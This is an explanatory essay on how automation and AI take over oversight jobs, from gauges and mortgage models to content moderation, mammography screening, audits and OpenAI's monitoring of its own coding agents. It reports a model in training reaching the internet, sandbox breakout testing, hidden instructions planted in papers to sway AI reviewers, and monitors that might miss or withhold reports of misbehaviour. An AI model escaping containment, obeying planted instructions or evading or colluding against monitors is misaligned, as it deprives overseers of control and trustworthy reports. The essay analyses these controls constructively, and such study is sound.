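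A model of this kind uses past loans to estimate *p*, the probability that an applicant will default. In simplified form, the lender should approve the loan if

*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *G*

where *L* is the loss from a default and *G* is the profit from a loan that the borrower repays. If a default costs $60,000 and a good loan earns $6,000, the lender should approve applicants whose risk of default is below about 9%.

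Mortgage approval suited this method because most of the inputs were already data: income, debts, the size of the loan and the applicant's record of repayment. Lenders could also see from defaults which approvals had been mistakes, and use thousands of such cases to improve the model.

The models also changed the criteria for approving loans. Underwriters had paid close attention to how much of a borrower's income went on debt payments. Foote and colleagues report that this ratio adds little to a model's ability to predict default, so the new systems allowed borrowers to take on more debt relative to their income. This change shows that lenders wanted more from the systems than a copy of their underwriters' judgement.

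However, defaults don't show a lender which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Defaults can also arrive too late. Data from years of rising house prices gave lenders' models little evidence of what borrowers would do when prices fell, as they did across the United States from 2006.

Much of the paperwork for mortgages stayed slow after lending decisions had sped up. Fuster's *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* found that technology-based lenders processed applications about 20% faster than others, without more defaults. Their market share grew from 2% to 8% between 2010 and 2016. Lenders were still finding ways to speed up processing two decades after software had begun to make the main judgement.

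### Which part of each task went first

Machines may take over some parts of an oversight task and not others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a way to decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. It distinguishes four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The table shows roughly who or what did each part once the technology had spread.

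| Task | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a part's size | Gauge | Gauge | Machine, by a fixed limit | Machine removes the part |
| Watching for broken threads | Loom | Loom | Loom, by a fixed rule | Loom stops; weaver mends the thread |
| Monitoring an airliner's engines | Sensors | Computer, for known faults | Mostly pilots | Pilots and automatic systems |
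| Approving a mortgage | Mostly people | Model | Model in clear cases, people in others | Mostly people |

In the factory and on the aircraft, machines had to gather information before they could do anything else, because the information existed only in a physical object. For example, a gauge had to touch the shaft to measure it. Mortgage approval was automated in a different order. Software did the analysis and made many of the choices while people still collected the documents.

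People seem to have kept more control over the response to a fault when a mistaken response could do more harm. If a machine throws away a good bottle or stops a loom for no reason, the factory loses a little money. An unnecessary engine shutdown in flight could be dangerous, so pilots kept most of the control over shutdowns even though computers could detect the fault.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods object to a related scheme, a list of ten levels from fully manual to fully automatic. As *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) explains, they think such lists treat automation as substitution, as if a designer could replace selected tasks without changing the rest of the work. The history of looms supports their objection, since mills gave weavers more looms to tend when looms began to stop themselves. Parasuraman and colleagues accept the general point that automation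 changes human activity and does not merely replace it. The stages can still show what machines took over first, but not what the person's job became.

### Bainbridge's argument

In many cases, the person's job became watching the machine. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for faults and take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge thought this arrangement made people unsuited to both tasks.

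One is monitoring. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a summary of the paper, quotes a passage about experiments on attention, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the basic monitoring, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm itself stops working, which is an even rarer event.

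The operators' other task is to take over from the automatic system. Operators learn to control a process by doing it and seeing the results, and automation removes most of that practice. They also need time to work out what state the process is in, and they may not have that time in an emergency. Bainbridge concluded that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

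Bright found that operators of advanced machines needed less skill, but he was describing machines in normal operation, while Bainbridge was worried about faults. Braverman gives an example from a French coal-tar distillery, where better measuring devices helped cut the time needed to train a good distiller from six months to three weeks. Three weeks of training could be enough for almost every working day but far too little for handling a serious fault. Employers who set pay and training according to normal operation will therefore tend to have operators on duty who lack the skill to handle a failure.

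Later authors have mostly agreed with Bainbridge. Strauch (2017), in a paper also titled *Ironies of Automation*, drew on research and accident investigations and found the problems still unresolved. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* used case studies in three fields and found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. It also found a new irony in cloud computing, where cheap computing can make systems less dependable when developers use it to bypass company procedures.

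*The ironies of human factors* (2025) calls variation in what operators do an indispensable asset, though specialists in human error often see it as a weakness to eliminate or control. The paper argues that few of the specialists' own solutions would work without it. For instance, a pilot may have to adapt a checklist to a fault that its writers did not foresee. This suggests that replacing a poor monitor with a machine could also remove a good problem-solver. The evidence about attention still holds, since a person can be inventive in an emergency and still fail to notice that one has begun.

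The argument about attention does not apply to the weavers, because they had to tend their looms so often. A plain loom needed a new bobbin about every eight minutes, so a weaver with eight looms had to attend to one of them about once a minute. Automation can also make a system safer overall even if people monitor it poorly. Airline accident rates have fallen greatly since the 1980s, when two-pilot crews became normal, although better engines and training also contributed. The overall effect on safety depends on how the faults that people miss compare with the errors that the automation prevents.

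### When checking came before doing

In weaving, metalworking and flying, machines did much of the work before they checked it. One reason is that mechanising the work made it cheaper to mechanise the checking. A power loom or automatic lathe makes the same thing in the same place at high speed, so a device that inspects its output has uniform items to measure and enough of them to repay its cost. A device that checked the output of one handloom would have been harder to build and would have saved much less.

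Mortgage approval is the clear exception. Lenders automated the judgement while people still did much of the file preparation. Each application already consisted largely of numbers, so lenders needed no special sensor. They also had many applications from the start, and they learned from defaults how well the model was working. They would have had none of these advantages in automating the assessment of an unusual business with no comparable borrowers, even though the underwriter's job title might have been the same.

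Supervising people was hardly automated before AI. By the 1960s computers were taking over scheduling, which *Automation* calls an important prerogative of the foreman. The article even considered the foreman's job under threat. But scheduling was the part of the job that consisted of data. A foreman also had to notice that two workers were quarrelling or that a new one was afraid of the machine, and gauges and credit files didn't record such things.

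## AI in oversight roles today

Current AI systems can read complaints, program code and medical images, so they can help with far more oversight work than gauges and credit models could. Their share of the work varies widely. TikTok's software removes most rule-breaking posts in the EU without human review, while a human auditor must still sign a company's accounts.

### Four degrees

AI can fill an oversight role to four degrees:

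- **Adviser:** AI comments on a case, and a person examines it and decides.
- **Filter:** AI examines every case first and selects the ones that people will examine.
- **One of two checkers:** AI replaces one of two people who would each have examined the case.
- **Sole judge:** AI decides, and the decision takes effect before any person has looked at the case.

Suppose two clerks each check the same 1,000 expense claims a month, for a total of 2,000 checks. If AI advises them, they still make 2,000 checks, though perhaps faster. If AI replaces one clerk, 1,000 human checks remain. If AI filters out 900 ordinary claims and both clerks examine the other 100, they make 200 checks. If AI is the sole judge, a person checks a claim only if an employee complains.

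A filter can save more labour than a second checker because people don't review the claims it lets through. But this also means that if it passes a forged receipt, no clerk will see it. To know how much human oversight a process has, one needs to know how many cases people examine, not just whether a person takes part.

### Content moderation

AI acts as sole judge most often in content moderation, where it decides whether a post, advert or product listing breaks a platform's rules. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give a reason for each decision to restrict content and to submit that reason to a public database. In a recent 180-day period, 367 platforms submitted about 3.8 billion such decisions, and 43% were fully automated, according to the European Commission.

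The 43% figure is weak evidence about social media, because most of the decisions come from Google Shopping and concern product listings. "Automated" can also refer to simple programs, such as one that recognises copies of a banned video.

TikTok reported that it removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and that automated systems removed 94.1% of them with no human review (Drecksler, 2026). People were involved in the other 6 million or so removals. TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the region, 41% fewer than in October 2024. This is some of the clearest evidence that an oversight job is shrinking, though the company may also have moved some of the work to staff elsewhere.

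TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals and 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. For the second half, it reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions had been "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. Accuracy may have fallen as the volume grew, but the two figures may not be comparable, because the earlier one covers TikTok's moderation systems in general and the EU introduced a standard reporting format in between. At the later error rate of 2.4%, the automated removals of early 2026 would include more than 2 million mistakes. Neither accuracy figure counts rule-breaking posts that the software failed to remove.

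Since the law took effect, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them, according to the European Commission. This is compatible with high accuracy, because people mostly appeal when they think the platform is wrong. For example, if software removes 1,000 posts, 24 of them by mistake, its removals are 97.6% accurate. If 80 users appeal, including all 24 whose posts were removed by mistake, the platform should reverse 30% of the appeals.

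Users can also take disputes to independent bodies. These had reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. One body, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with 65% of the removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services. These cases are too few and too unusual to give a general error rate. In most disputes about suspended accounts, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre could not review the decision independently.

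Moderation relies on users to notice mistakes, much as the automatic telephone exchange relied on callers. This works better for wrongful removals than for harmful posts left online, because someone who posts a scam won't report it.

### Breast-cancer screening

The best evidence on AI as one of two checkers comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI.

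In the AI group, a commercial system scored each examination for cancer risk from 1 to 10. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. It therefore advised radiologists, replaced most second readings, and selected which examinations got a second human reader.

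Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* puts the reduction in reading workload at 44%. If *f* is the share of examinations that two radiologists still read, the saving is

saving = 1 − (1 + *f*) / 2 = (1 − *f*) / 2

A saving of 44% corresponds to an *f* of about 12%. The saving cannot exceed 50% under this arrangement, because at least one radiologist reads every examination.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, although AusDoc's headline presents it as a 12% cut. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI, and the top of the interval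 is 18% higher, so screening with AI narrowly met that standard.

The AI group did better on sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom screening correctly flags, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups, so screening with AI found more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms.

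Based on these figures, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, which matches the 29% increase that Lund University reports. Screening with AI therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the AI group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would probably have gone undetected until at least the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have been growing too slowly to do harm, and the trial's two-year follow-up cannot distinguish those from the dangerous ones.

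AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that the results could justify using AI to free radiologists for other clinical work. The trial supports removing the second reader in most cases. It does not show what would happen if software cleared women without any radiologist, because no woman in the trial was screened that way.

### Code, scientific papers and accounts

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's changes before they become part of a program. AI has mostly had an advisory role in this work. In 2025, for example, GitHub's AI reviewer could comment on a change, but its review did not count towards the approvals a project required. Many teams also use automated tests, which can block a faulty change without a human decision. Automated testing is much older than language models, and the tests check only what somebody thought to test.

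AI agents now write code faster than people can read it, which gives employers a reason to give AI a larger role in code review. If a team still requires a person to approve each change, that person may approve changes without really reading them. The AI's review would then be the only real check on the code, even if its official role were still advisory.

In peer review, where scientists judge each other's papers before publication, AI has also had a mainly advisory role. The organisers of ICLR 2025, a large AI conference, ran a randomised experiment in which an AI system commented on reviews that people had submitted, for instance when a criticism was too vague. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments changed their reviews. For its 2026 conference, the AI association AAAI added an AI-written review, without a score, to the human reviews in the first round. The ICLR experiment shows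 that AI can improve how reviews are written, but not whether it can tell a correct paper from a wrong one. That is harder to measure because a paper's mistakes may take years to be found.

The people whose work is under review can also try to influence an AI reviewer. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably. Breast screening doesn't involve this kind of deception, so AI's success there may not carry over to peer review, auditing or moderation.

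AI is attractive in financial auditing mainly because it can read every record. If ten of a company's 50,000 invoices are false, an auditor who examines 100 at random has about a 2% chance of finding even one of them. Software can examine all 50,000 and select the few hundred most unusual for a person to investigate. Real auditors improve their chances by concentrating on large or risky items, so software's advantage is smaller than in this example.

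It is unclear how well automated audit tools work in practice. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, found in 2025 that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how their tools affected audit quality. UK law still requires the senior auditor responsible for a company's audit to sign the report in their own name.

Banks similarly use filters to look for money laundering. Software monitors payments, employees investigate the ones it flags, and in the UK a nominated officer decides whether to report them to the authorities. Such a filter can be useful even if most of its alerts are false, provided the bank has enough people to investigate them.

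### Inside AI companies

AI companies need to oversee AI systems that work too fast for people to follow. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company does this. A detailed Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that a model in training can take many actions without a person looking at each one. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its most advanced models when they operate tools.

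In an earlier version of this monitoring, OpenAI had its own model GPT-5.4 examine tens of millions of sessions in which AI agents wrote code for its staff. The monitor referred about 1,000 of them to people, according to AI News, so human reviewers saw fewer than one session in 10,000. IT Brief Australia reports that the monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic.

An incident on 20 September 2026 gives some idea of how machines and people divided the work of oversight. An OpenAI model in training gained limited access to the internet. As 日本時事新聞 reports, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. Under the procedure OpenAI described in November, the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The company can also halt a research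 model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

In that emergency, software alone can decide whether to stop, because an unnecessary stop wastes some computing time while a late one could be dangerous. With airliner engines, an unnecessary stop was the greater danger.

People at OpenAI have kept the larger decisions. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use and then to public release. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the board of OpenAI's controlling foundation oversees them. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models test its isolated research systems by trying to break out of them. The company uses AI as a tester, a filter and sometimes the sole judge in one safety programme.

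Oversight is expensive even when AI does the checks instead of people. Safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing OpenAI uses during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A company under pressure to cut costs could monitor less.

In November 2026, OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' behaviour, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangement includes work on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Evaluating the monitoring systems is a role that hardly existed before AI companies began using AI to monitor AI.

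### What determines AI's role

The table compares the six roles on the factors that seem to matter most.

| Role | AI's main role | Volume | When mistakes come to light | Cost of missing a problem | Named person must sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Sole judge | Billions of decisions | On appeal, or never | Usually small, sometimes severe | No |
| Monitoring AI agents | Filter, and sole judge in some emergencies | Tens of millions of sessions | Sometimes only after an incident | Possibly very large | Not for each session |
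| Breast screening | One of two checkers, in MASAI | One examination per woman per round | Often within two years | Severe for the patient | A radiologist reads each examination |
| Financial audit | Filter | Every transaction in a ledger | After months or years | Large losses for investors | Yes, in the UK |
| Code review | Adviser | Many changes a day | When the program fails, or later | Depends on the program | Depends on the employer |
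| Peer review | Adviser | Thousands of papers at a large conference | After years, or never | Wasted research, sometimes harm | An editor or committee decides |

All six roles use mainly digital inputs, although auditors also count stock and interview managers. This probably explains why the six don't include inspectors who search building sites for hazards, but it can't explain the differences between the six roles.

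How much oversight is automated seems to depend more on the volume of work than on the harm a missed problem could do. Missing a dangerous action by an AI agent could do far more harm than missing an error in a scientific paper, yet people review a much smaller share of agent sessions than of papers. Nobody could hire enough people to read tens of millions of sessions at the speed the agents work, so without AI monitors there would, in practice, be much less monitoring. People have kept more of the work where they can still handle the volume, as in breast screening.

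How easily someone can undo a mistake also matters. A platform can restore a post the next day, but a clinic can't reverse the harm from finding a tumour two years late. It also helps if mistakes show up quickly, because the employer can then find out whether the AI is good enough. Monitoring AI agents is again an exception, since a serious failure may be rare and hard to notice.

Six roles are too few to separate these influences. The sample also includes only roles with published evidence, so it probably contains more successful uses of AI than a random sample would.

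### Laws that require human or outside oversight

The Digital Services Act lets platforms use software to remove posts, but if a user complains, the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Suitably qualified staff must supervise the decision. Requiring human involvement at this stage costs much less than requiring human review of every post, but it protects only users who know they can appeal and do so.

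The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) creates new oversight work. From 2028, companies that develop the most advanced AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance with the law's safety requirements. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor must describe the methods and material used, list the personnel involved and assess the developer's internal controls. A lead auditor must sign to certify the results.

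The audit provisions don't mention auditors' own use of AI. A firm could apparently have an AI system read the developer's records, test its controls and draft the report, as long as the firm is competent and follows generally accepted auditing standards. Whoever signs the report takes responsibility for it, but might not have read the evidence. The ban on financial interests also doesn't obviously stop an auditor from using a model made by the company it is auditing.

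Auditing standards for AI safety hardly exist yet. CNHI reports that a state senator, John Curran, complained that an early version of the bill would have let his next-door neighbour do the audit. Later amendments specified who may do the audits, but a lobbyist for TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The objection is reasonable, although the industry has an interest in weaker rules, because two competent auditors or two AI systems could disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate.

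At the federal level, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 that includes independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Six of them have since agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment to hire an auditor also doesn't specify how much of that work the auditor may give to AI.

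These rules will probably create well-paid jobs, but not many. The Illinois law requires audits only of large developers, and the White House commitments cover six companies. TikTok alone had about 2,600 fewer moderators in the EU in early 2026 than in October 2024. Laws seem more likely to keep a person responsible for the final decision than to preserve the number of people who check.

### Can AI check AI?

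The main worry about AI checkers is that they may share the faults of the AI they check. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and a company may use the same model to do the work and to check it. Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models acting as judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. When the Center for AI Safety tested an AI judge on freelance projects, it passed almost three times as many as human judges did, though either shared faults or leniency could explain the difference.

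A checker's average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose an AI system writes a set of records containing 50 mistakes. A human checker misses 20% of mistakes of any kind. An AI checker misses only 10% of the mistakes people make, but 60% of those made by a model like itself.

| Who checks the AI's records | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|
| Person only | 50 × 0.2 = 10 |
| AI only | 50 × 0.6 = 30 |
| Both | 50 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 6 |

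The AI would do better than the person on human work but three times as badly on these records. Adding the AI to the human check would still help if the person and the AI miss mistakes independently. Shared faults are therefore a stronger argument against replacing people with AI checkers than against using both.

There is good evidence that AI catches things people miss. The strongest comes from MASAI, a trial of AI in breast cancer screening, but it doesn't test whether an AI misses errors made by another AI with the same faults. In more relevant work, OpenAI researchers reported in 2024 that models trained to criticise code found more bugs in AI-written programs than paid human reviewers did. The models also reported problems that did not exist. People working with them found about as many bugs as the models alone and raised fewer false alarms. At least for ordinary programming mistakes,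 shared faults did not cancel out the AI's advantage over human reviewers.

OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents also caught everything that employees had reported independently, along with problems they had not reported. This is encouraging, but the test isn't very demanding, since employees report only what they notice. It also can't show how the monitor would handle an agent trying to avoid detection. A model checking its own work might miss misbehaviour, or might detect it and still not report it. Using several monitors, including older models, as OpenAI does, should reduce both risks unless all the models have the same weakness.

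People could check the monitor by examining a random sample of the sessions it passed. By a statistical rule of thumb, if *n* randomly chosen cases contain no problems, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. After 300 clean sessions, a company could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of passed sessions contain a problem. But 1% of ten million sessions is 100,000. To show that the rate was below one in a million, people would have to examine about three million sessions without finding a problem, and the monitor was meant to reduce that kind of workload.

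For rare and serious failures, it is more practical to plant known examples of misbehaviour and count how many the monitor catches. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays. Such tests need far fewer cases, but an AI system may misbehave in a way that nobody thought to include.
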